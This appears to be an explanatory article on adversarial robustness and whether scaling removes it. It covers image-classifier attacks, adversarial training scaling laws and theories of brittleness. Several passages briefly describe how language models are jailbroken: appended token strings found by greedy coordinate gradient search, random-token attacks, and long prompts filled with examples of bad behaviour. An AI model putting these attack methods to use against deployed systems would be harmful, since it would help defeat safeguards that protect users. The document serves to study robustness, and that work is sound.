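# Adversarial vulnerability that persists as AI models grow stronger

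## Adversarial attacks and the expectation that scale would stop them

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of machine-learning models that do well on ordinary inputs to fail on inputs chosen to make them fail. An image classifier can mislabel a photograph after a change too faint for a person to notice. A program that plays the board game Go better than any professional can lose to an opponent that amateurs beat. A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests can comply when someone adds a string of odd text to the end of one.

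Much of the recent progress in AI has come from scale, which means using networks with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more training data and more computation. Scale has removed failings that researchers once expected to need special remedies, which raises the question of whether it will also remove adversarial vulnerability.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named such inputs "adversarial examples". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) traces earlier research on fooling learning systems back to 2004.

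### Average case and worst case

A handwritten-digit classifier that correctly labels 9,900 of 10,000 images it was not trained on has an average-case accuracy of 99%. An attacker could then search for a small change to each image that makes the classifier mislabel it, without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount. If the search succeeds on every image, the classifier's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still gets right under attack, is 0%. The network is the same, but robust accuracy is measured on the worst input found near each image instead of on the randomly drawn image itself.

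Real networks come close to this. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. It classified every training image correctly and misclassified only 1.54% of the test images. Yet distortions averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. In their experiments, random noise about fifteen times as large still left 51% of digits correctly classified, although a person could hardly read them.

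The failures therefore have little to do with how much an image changes. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can only go up or down by one fixed step, there are 2^784 variants (roughly 10^236), far too many for a test set to explore. A directed search can find failures without trying them all. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about rare accidents, noting that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion.

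Robustness, in the sense used from here on, is how well a system does on the worst inputs an attacker may choose. For a classifier *f*, one common way to write it down is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x')\le \epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an ordinary input, *y* is its correct label, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets more wrong. *D* measures how far the altered input *x′* is from the original, and ε is the largest distance the attacker is allowed. Without the "max", the formula gives the ordinary average loss, which standard training reduces. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks made against it, reduces the version with the "max".

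### What an attacker does

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define adversarial examples as ordinary inputs plus "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Attackers usually find them with the same kind of calculation used in training. A training algorithm computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for the pixels instead, and adjusts them to raise the loss. Szegedy and colleagues tried to find the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label.

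Attacks on language models swap whole tokens, the word fragments these models read, because text has no pixels to adjust slightly. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) use a method called greedy coordinate gradient, which adds ten tokens to the end of a prompt. In each round, it uses the gradient to shortlist promising single-token swaps, tests them and keeps the best. They also use a much cruder method, which appends ten random tokens and redraws them until the model fails. In a game, the attacker trains an opponent against one particular program.

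None of this means much without a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, what they may see and what resources they may use. Carlini and colleagues describe attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. Goals vary with the application. Makers of a malware detector, for example, worry much more about malicious programs passing as harmless than about the reverse. Research on images mostly limits attackers' capabilities to tiny changes, assuming that these cannot alter what a picture shows. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit matches real attackers poorly, because someone disguising malware can rewrite as much of it as they like, provided it still works. They defend the limit as a minimum, since a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

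An attacker's knowledge of a model usually depends on their level of access. White-box access includes the model's weights and gradients, while black-box access is limited to its outputs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) uses an intermediate level, gray-box access, in which the attacker can run the network on any input but cannot see the weights. Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a model. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fair share of their adversarial examples also fooled networks trained from scratch on entirely separate data, so an attacker can sometimes build a substitute network, find adversarial examples for it, and use them against the original model.

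Security engineers assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, so the meaningful test is an adaptive attack, one designed against the specific defense. An old attack may fail even if the model is no more robust. For example, some defenses scramble the gradients that the attack uses to search for adversarial inputs, but those inputs still exist and still fool the model.

The other common score is the attack success rate. Howe and colleagues count only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack, so that errors it would have made anyway don't count as successful attacks. If an attack flips 6,930 of the 9,900 digits in the example above, its success rate is 70%, while the classifier's robust accuracy is 29.7% of all 10,000. For language models, the rate may refer to success on a single attempt or within some number of attempts, and the two can differ enormously. An attack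 that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

### Strong and weak forms of the scaling hypothesis

Gwern's (2020) essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, prompted by OpenAI's language model GPT-3, is the fullest statement of the optimistic view. Gwern argues that once researchers have an architecture that keeps improving with size, they need only train larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. In this account, small networks trained on narrow data rely on memorized fragments and superficial features, but more general solutions replace these shortcuts as data and models grow.

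The strong form of the scaling hypothesis holds that more compute, data and parameters will by themselves fix the remaining weaknesses, including adversarial ones. A decent argument for this is that if attacks work by exploiting shortcuts, a network that no longer relies on them should be hard to attack. The weak form holds that scale improves most abilities, but that some goals, possibly including robustness, need their own training objective.

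Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that error on held-out data falls as a power law with training compute, from a strong one, that new abilities also appear unpredictably along the way. The weak version is well supported, but it concerns average error, and a network's average loss can keep falling while the worst loss near each input stays the same. They object that the strong version never specifies which abilities will appear or when. A similar objection applies to the expectation that scale will stop adversarial attacks, because its supporters can always say that the latest vulnerable model was too small.

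To be testable, the strong form has to predict that, among models trained only on ordinary data, larger ones resist attacks better across tasks, and that this gain keeps up with attackers who also use more compute. The weak form predicts an inconsistent trend or none in these models, and a clear one in models trained to resist attacks. Early experiments by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, described in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), look like what the weak form predicts. Robustness improved clearly with size in adversarially trained models but little in the others.

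*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) gives a general reason to expect adversarial vulnerability to persist as models grow stronger. It compares scaling to building a telescope, which is useful only if there is an image to capture and a mechanism to record it. Scaling similarly requires data rich enough to keep learning from and an objective that keeps moving the model closer to that data. Adversarial inputs rarely occur in ordinary data, so by this reasoning a model could match its data ever more closely and gain little protection against someone who searches for inputs it gets wrong.

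### Who expected scale to be enough

It is surprisingly hard to find advocates of scaling who say outright that larger models will outgrow adversarial examples. Gwern writes that training on more and harder tasks brings more human-like "performance, generalization, and robustness", but this refers to robustness in general. Gwern raises adversarial robustness in a footnote, asking whether it might be part of what large image models are still acquiring after their test scores level off. The essay also counts Go among the successes of scale, crediting AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, with superhuman play free of "delusions". Two years later, Wang and colleagues beat KataGo, a program trained in much the same way, in more than 97% of games.

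Most of those who state the expectation doubt it. Wang and colleagues reason that if gains in average performance carried over to the worst case, scaling "would naturally lead to robustness", and they conclude from their result that "capabilities are not enough". Carlini and colleagues had already called robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". Gleave (2024), in the FAR.AI talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, gives more attention to the hopeful argument that more compute and data might solve this problem, as they did others that had withstood a decade of research. In the experiments Gleave then describes, though, making models a thousand times larger had a weak effect that varied from task to task.

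Many of the skeptical results come from FAR.AI, whose researchers also took part in the Go work, but researchers at OpenAI, a company with no obvious motive to play down scaling, have expressed similar doubts. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) judge that larger pretraining runs without adversarial training have brought "limited (if any)" improvement in robustness.

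Howe and colleagues cite several studies in which bigger image models, or more unlabeled training images, did improve robustness, and one in which larger language models were somewhat harder for human testers to break. They also cite cases where scale hurts. For example, attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behavior often work better on larger models, which can take in more examples. Gleave guesses that enough adversarial training should stop attacks that use strings of odd tokens, but that jailbreaks resembling social engineering could get worse as models learn more from their data.

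### Four quantities that "scale" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from using "scale" to mean several things. Model size is the number of parameters, and pretraining data and compute usually grow with it. Defense compute is what a developer uses to make the model resist attacks, chiefly through adversarial training. Attack compute is what an attacker uses to search for attacks that work. Inference-time compute is what the model uses on each answer or move, through longer reasoning or deeper search. Zaremba and colleagues varied inference-time compute and the attacker's resources together. They let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without any adversarial training for the tasks they tested, and gave the attackers longer prompts or more attempts.

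Companies releasing a new model have often raised the first, second and fourth together, while attackers have been raising the third. If the new model proves harder to break, no one can tell from the comparison which change was responsible. The quantities also interact. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra inference-time compute did little to protect a vision-language model that had received only light adversarial training, though it helped more when the attacked images stayed closer to the model's training data.

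Attack compute is the biggest complication in comparing model sizes, because testers have to cap it somewhere. Suppose an attack needs about 500 tries to break either of two models, and each try uses one unit of compute on the small model and ten on the large one. With 1,000 units for each model, the attacker breaks the small one using half the budget but runs out after 100 tries on the large one. A chart of success rate against size would make scale appear to bring robustness, when the large model only takes more compute to query. Howe and colleagues saw something like this in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Models of different sizes took similar numbers of attack steps to break, but attacking the larger ones always took more compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). To compare sizes fairly, Howe and colleagues divide the attacker's compute by the compute used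 to pretrain the same model.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports successful attacks on seven defenses for image classifiers, comes close to saying that making an attack slower adds no security: if breaking one model takes a second and breaking another takes ten, the second model is no more robust. That seems right for a one-off factor of ten, since attackers can wait and hardware gets cheaper, but it would be too strict as a general rule. Encryption also relies on the amount of computation needed to break it, and it works because the computation required grows much faster for the attacker than for the defender.

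In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) define robustness partly by how much compute it takes to train an opponent that defeats a program. They separately consider how efficiently the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching more before each move. On this view, the important measure is how much more compute an attacker needs for each extra unit the defender uses. Gleave points out that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, so a budget that was realistic for attacks on a small model may be too low for a large one.

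## Image classifiers: adversarial training and its scaling laws

Image classification has the longest record of how much robustness a developer can gain from compute. Since 2017, researchers have attacked much the same photographs under the same limit on how much an attack may alter them. Most of the lasting progress has come from adversarial training, and there are now enough results to fit curves and estimate how much robustness further compute would add.

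### Training on attacked images

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels square, and each pixel has three color values from 0 to 255. The attacker has white-box access and may raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Researchers write this limit as 8/255. It applies to each value separately, so an attack can change all 3,072 values at once.

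Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its present form in 2017, as one optimization problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The "max" is the worst-case loss from the general formula for robustness, where δ is the change to the image and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. The "min" means that the developer chooses weights θ to keep this loss low.

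Nobody can compute the "max" exactly for a network of useful size, so training relies on the worst change that a short search can find. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random permitted change and repeats one update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big)$$

Using only the sign of the gradient moves every color value by the same step α, typically 2/255, in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection, "proj", then pulls any value past the limit back to it. A value that starts 3 levels above the original and keeps rising goes to 5, then 7, then 8, where it stops. Ten steps are more than enough to cross the permitted range, from 8 levels below the original to 8 above.

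The training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these attacked images, then moves on to the next batch. It has to compute new attacks for each batch because a change that fooled the network a thousand updates ago may not fool it now.

This makes training take a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measure that computation in forward passes, or runs of one image through the network. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, one to get the output and two to compute gradients for the weights. Each attack step takes about two, since it needs gradients only for the image. Ten attack steps therefore take 20 forward passes, plus one to get the network's output on the clean image. The weight update takes another six, because it uses both the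 clean and the attacked version of each image. The total is 27, nine times as many as ordinary training.

The update needs both the clean and the attacked image because the loss function, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the clean image. The penalty grows as the network's output on the attacked image moves away from its output on the clean one. The developer sets the penalty's weight, and so decides how much ordinary accuracy to risk for robustness.

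### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2017 to 2026

Madry's group reached a robust accuracy of 44%. By 2023 the best figure was 71%, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Bartoldson's team raised it to 73.71% in 2024. The record in July 2026 was 75.28%, according to a survey of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The record-holding network has the same architecture as Bartoldson's, but other researchers modified it after training. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress there has stalled, perhaps partly because researchers have moved on to language models.

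To find out what had driven the earlier gains, Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained 320 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters. They varied the loss function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and other details. Some networks also trained on a million synthetic images, which a generative model had produced to resemble CIFAR-10. The team fitted a model that predicts a network's robust accuracy from its training recipe. The most useful predictors were synthetic data, the loss function and the number of parameters. Without synthetic images, results depended heavily on the loss function and on whether the team averaged the weights over the course of training. Those choices mattered less, and network size mattered more, when the networks trained on synthetic images.

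All recent scores come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. This makes networks comparable, but it gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might fool a network on more images. Certified accuracy, which comes with a proof, gives a lower bound. Some unusual defenses have scored well against AutoAttack and then failed badly against an adaptive attack. Adversarial training has a better record. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the early models trained this way withstood many thorough evaluations.

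Making networks more robust also makes them less accurate on unattacked images. The record network labels 93.6% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Some of that difference comes from architecture, so Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 percentage points less accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the average gap was 17.5 points, and the most robust network labeled only 44.78% of images correctly under attack.

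### A formula for robust loss

Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wanted to know whether the remaining failures on CIFAR-10 came only from too little scale. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a standard image architecture, with 6 to 316 million parameters. They generated up to 100 million synthetic images and showed each to a network about once, instead of reusing the 50,000 real training images hundreds of times.

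They also varied the quality of these images, partly by letting the generator take fewer steps. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when the two match. Their seven sets of images had FIDs ranging from 35.54 down to 1.65.

Their main formula, slightly rearranged, predicts the loss under attack from the number of parameters *N*, the number of training images *D* and the FID:

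$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term in the loss formula shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third depends only on image quality, so scaling does not reduce it. Worse images raise the third term and lower the second, so more of the loss is irreducible and extra data helps less. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the basic constants to 40 training runs on their best images and the two quality exponents to runs on three sets of poorer images. The formula then predicted the losses on two held-out sets.

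A regression converts loss into accuracy using roughly 1.2575 − 0.7496*L*. The record network of 2024 is a good test because it was larger than any network used for the fit. It had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples, including repeats. At an FID of 1.65, the three loss terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to 0.695. The predicted accuracy is therefore 73.7%, and the measured accuracy was 73.71%. The match is a little lucky, because the regression is based on a slightly weaker attack than AutoAttack, and one training image in eight was real.

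In this example the third term makes up four-fifths of the loss. If the network and the dataset grew without limit but the quality of the synthetic images stayed the same, accuracy would level off at about 84%. With perfect synthetic images, the third term would fall to 0.48 and accuracy would level off at about 90%.

The formula also implied that the network that had set the previous record, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Using the same compute, Bartoldson's team trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. They found that, with good synthetic data, network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate, as in language models.

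The 90% plateau is much less certain than the formula's predictions for nearby cases. No network in the study exceeded 74%, so the plateau is extrapolated from far below it. The team also fitted a more complex formula, in which poor images limit how much extra data can help. Its irreducible loss is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which the same regression converts to an accuracy of about 87%. Both formulas describe only one architecture and one way of training, and a better method could have a different plateau.

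### The compute needed to reach human level

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, about 90%, through adversarial training would take roughly 10^30 FLOP, even with unlimited perfect training images. By their estimate, this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 top GPUs of the time, such as Nvidia's H100.

The estimate's arithmetic is correct. Three thousand years is about 9.5 × 10^10 seconds, so 25,000 GPUs would supply 2.4 × 10^15 GPU-seconds. To complete 10^30 operations, each GPU would have to perform about 4.2 × 10^14 per second. The H100's peak speed in the estimate's number format is about 5 × 10^14, so the estimate requires the chips to run close to their limit for the full 3,000 years. At 40% of peak, the computation would take more than 6,000 years. Faster chips would shorten that time but not reduce the amount of computation.

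With that budget, the formula gives a network of about 3 trillion parameters, trained on about 45 trillion images to classify pictures 32 pixels wide into ten classes. It predicts an accuracy of about 89%.

Debenedetti and colleagues reached a similarly bleak result with a simpler method. They fitted a power law to the best robust accuracy at each level of training compute, and found that accuracy is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.01. Ten times the compute would therefore multiply accuracy by 1.023, lifting a network from 71% to about 72.7%, while multiplying the electricity bill by almost nine.

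If their curve continued, going from 71% to 90% would take about ten orders of magnitude more compute. Bartoldson's estimate is about nine orders of magnitude above the compute used for the 2024 record. The two estimates may agree less closely than they appear to, because the curve's exponent is rounded to 0.01 and the unrounded value could imply anything from seven to twenty orders of magnitude. The power law would also eventually pass 100%, so it can only describe the range that the researchers tested, which spans about two orders of magnitude.

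The two studies' predictions differ more for the next increase in compute than for the eventual limit on robustness. Bartoldson's formula predicts that ten times the compute of the 2024 record, divided well between parameters and images, would add about 2.4 points, compared with 1.7 in Debenedetti's study. This is probably because Debenedetti's team never used more than a million synthetic images, so their extra compute went into larger networks, longer training and more attack steps. By either estimate, more compute for defense improves robustness on CIFAR-10, but the compute required rises much faster than the robustness gained. Bartoldson's team concludes that the field needs more efficient training methods and better architectures.

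### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A score of 100% on this benchmark may be impossible. The 8/255 limit is meant to stop an attack from changing what a picture shows, but on images this small, changing pixel values by 8 levels can be enough to make a horse look like a dog to a person.

To see how often this happens, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their record network got wrong under attack. Three team members and GPT-4 labeled the attacked versions, and the three people then labeled the clean ones. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, of which they labeled about 64% correctly. GPT-4 labeled 44% correctly. If the people would also have correctly labeled all 7,371 images that the network got right under attack, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%.

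The team classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. An image counted as valid if at least two of its four labelers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a clear picture of something other than the original label, and most labelers made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed nothing recognizable.

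The network fell 26.3 points short of a perfect score, and invalid images account for 7.3 of those points, a little over a quarter. Another part of the shortfall is unrelated to attacks, because the network also mislabels 6.3% of the clean images, though some images may belong to both groups. Most of the remaining errors are on images that people can still recognize but the network cannot.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. The network remains about as far behind people as before, with a gap of 17.0 points instead of 16.8. The objection is still right about the benchmark's ceiling, and 90% is a fairer target than 100%.

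Three labelers from the research group are a very small sample. The comparison also favors humans, because the attacks targeted the network. Nobody knows how accurate people would be on images optimized to fool humans. The human score closely matches the predicted plateau, which is suggestive, but with so few labelers and such a long extrapolation, the match could be partly a coincidence.

### ImageNet and larger networks

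ImageNet is a much larger test, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks usually take its photographs as inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives the attacker about 150,000 values to change, so the usual limit is half as large, at 4/255.

Robust accuracy has risen faster here than on CIFAR-10. The best networks reached about 47% in 2022, when *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* cited 47.42% for one of the strongest. Bunzel's survey gives 62.12% as the leaderboard record in July 2026. Outside the leaderboard, Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), beating the earlier record by 11.4 points.

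AdvXL applies adversarial training to very large networks and about a billion images collected from the web. It kept the computation manageable by doing most of the training on small images. The largest network was trained on about 12 billion samples at 84 pixels square, a seventh of the usual area, and then on about 45 million at higher resolutions. Each attack took two or three steps instead of ten. By contrast, 29 of the 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's survey used no outside images.

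The table compares this network with four others that *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested on a sample of 1,000 images.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |
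| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | about 1 billion | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Larger networks do better in both columns, but the rows differ in more than size. ResNet-101 had a shorter and simpler training schedule than the next three networks, and the AdvXL network had vastly more data. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that minor changes to the architecture, especially to the layers that first process the image, significantly affected robustness. Size doesn't always help even within one family of networks. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, the large version of XCiT did worse than the medium version against one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

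The AdvXL result is still the best evidence that large-scale adversarial training improves robustness in vision models. It suggests that small datasets and networks had limited robustness on ImageNet, whereas the best CIFAR-10 networks were already gaining little from more scale. No published scaling law for ImageNet is nearly as detailed as Bartoldson's for CIFAR-10, so it is hard to predict how much further scaling will improve robustness.

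The AdvXL network is still substantially vulnerable. It classifies 83.9% of images correctly without an attack, and the attack lowers that by 12.9 points, or about 15% of its correct answers. The damage is much greater when the limit applies to the total change across the image instead of the largest change to any one value. Wang, Li and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 46.7% in that test.

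Reznik and colleagues examined a different kind of failure. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted better. Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. This is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because each person's choice always matched exactly one of the two classifiers, so the average had to be about 50%.

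A better test uses 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Training against tiny changes to natural photographs evidently doesn't give a network the same category boundaries as people, and an attacker who isn't limited to tiny changes can exploit the difference.

### Large vision models without adversarial training

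All the networks discussed so far were trained on attacks, but the strong form of the scaling hypothesis is about networks that were not. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem to support it. The paper compares 36 vision models trained on datasets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Most of the models were trained only on ordinary images.

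They measured the attack success rate, averaged over six kinds of test. Across the models, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in this rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a 13.4-point drop. Larger models usually train on more data, so the team also fitted the two factors together. The effect of size barely changed, at 12.5 points, but the effect of data fell to 0.46 points. At that rate, moving from the smallest dataset to one about 18,000 times larger, the largest in the study, would lower the attack success rate by only 2 points.

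Data quality made more difference than quantity. The best model, Meta's DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Google's largest SigLIP models came close, but they trained on about 155 times as much data.

These results are weak evidence about adversarial robustness in the sense used here, because nobody searched for inputs that a particular model would get wrong. The six tests used random shifts in color and brightness, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the picture, manipulations involving added objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions of familiar things. Some of these alterations are severe, but the researchers fixed them in advance and applied them to every model alike. They did not use gradients, and they list gradient-based attacks as future work.

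A large model that copes well with blur and odd colors performs better on average on unusual pictures, which is valuable, but PGD could defeat it just as easily as it defeats a small model. Szegedy's digit classifier showed a similar gap, since heavy random noise hurt it far less than a directed search did.

Even on these milder tests, training aimed at the problem could make up for a lack of scale. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet50, an old network with 26 million parameters, for three more passes through ImageNet with a geometric pattern laid over half the images. They tested it on another such pattern at increasing strength. Six people labeled at least 93% of these pictures correctly at every strength. The retrained ResNet50 was one of the two models that came closest to their accuracy, well ahead of a CLIP model that had almost six times as many parameters and was trained on 2 billion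 images. The training carried over to patterns with new shapes, sizes and angles, but not to patterns in new colors.

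## Why a larger or better-trained network can still be fooled

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a network that labels 95% of ordinary images correctly can fail on images almost identical to them. Some imply that more parameters or more data should help, and others that neither will help much unless the training objective changes too.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation that needs only a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change every input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise the inputs with positive weights by ε and lower the inputs with negative weights by ε, or the reverse. This moves the score by

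$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \epsilon\,m\,n$$

where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, with ε = 8/255 and an average weight of 0.01, each change moves the score by only about 0.0003, but together they move it by about 0.96. That is enough to change the label of any image whose score was within 0.96 of the boundary between two classes.

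Random noise of the same size as the attack mostly cancels out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, raising or lowering each input at random typically moves the score by about 0.017, which is about 55 times less than the attack moves it. This fits the finding that digit classifiers still work under heavy noise but fail when someone searches for a change that fools them.

This argument depends on the number of inputs, not the number of parameters. Larger images should be easier to attack, because the attacker can make more small changes. Weights usually shrink as inputs are added, which slows the shift's growth but doesn't stop it. If the average weight falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, the shift still grows in proportion to √*n*.

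Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks are not linear overall. They tested this by treating a network as linear around each image and shifting every pixel by ε in one step, using only the sign of the gradient to choose the direction. On MNIST, with an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, while training on attacked images cut it to 17.9%.

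*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The study found that an image and its attacked version lay in different regions, and that a line in the attack's direction crossed significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, but a looser version could still be true, since a network might behave similarly in neighboring regions. The prediction about larger inputs has held up better. In experiments, *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as input size grew, even for networks designed to be more robust.

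Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that a deep network with enough units, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that resists attacks. However, ordinary training does not push the network to learn one.

### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Adversarial examples might exploit real information in the data instead of a defect in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature *f* as any number computed from an image. With two classes, labeled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after an attack:

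$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

The shape of an ear may be useful for recognizing a cat and also robust to an attacker's small changes. A faint pattern of pixels may predict "cat" just as well, although people can't see it and an attacker can easily reverse it. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, and both kinds of feature help reduce it, so a network learns both.

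To show that such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked entirely mislabeled. They altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as something else, then relabeled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labeled ones.

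When the new classes were chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. Small traces of the visible features could have contributed to that score. In a stricter version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible shapes would have been consistently wrong on the test. The network trained on these labels still reached 43.7%, so the invisible changes must have contained information that also helps to classify ordinary photographs.

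The researchers also ran the opposite experiment, building images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was substantially robust, even though its training included no adversarial examples.

This explanation also accounts for attacks that work on several networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn the same brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the mislabeled images, then trained five architectures on them. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from those images.

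Researchers dispute how useful the brittle patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The patterns also don't explain every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. Better training might plausibly remove these bugs, but it would not stop a network trained only for accuracy from using brittle patterns, because they improve accuracy, and a larger network may find more of them.

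### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

If brittle patterns help a network classify ordinary images, giving them up should make it less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this happens in a simple example with two classes, +1 and −1. One input matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the *d* other inputs is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted slightly toward the label.

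Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak inputs, each shifted by 0.03. Any one of them predicts the label correctly only about 51% of the time, but their average is correct about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each input by 0.06 can reverse the shift, which makes the average almost always wrong. The strong input withstands this attack because it is either +1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 is too small to flip its sign.

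A classifier that uses only the strong input is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack. To do better without an attack, a classifier has to rely on the weak inputs too. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this example, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 96% ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 76%, and at 99% it is at most 19%. The limit applies to every classifier, however large it is and however much data it is trained on.

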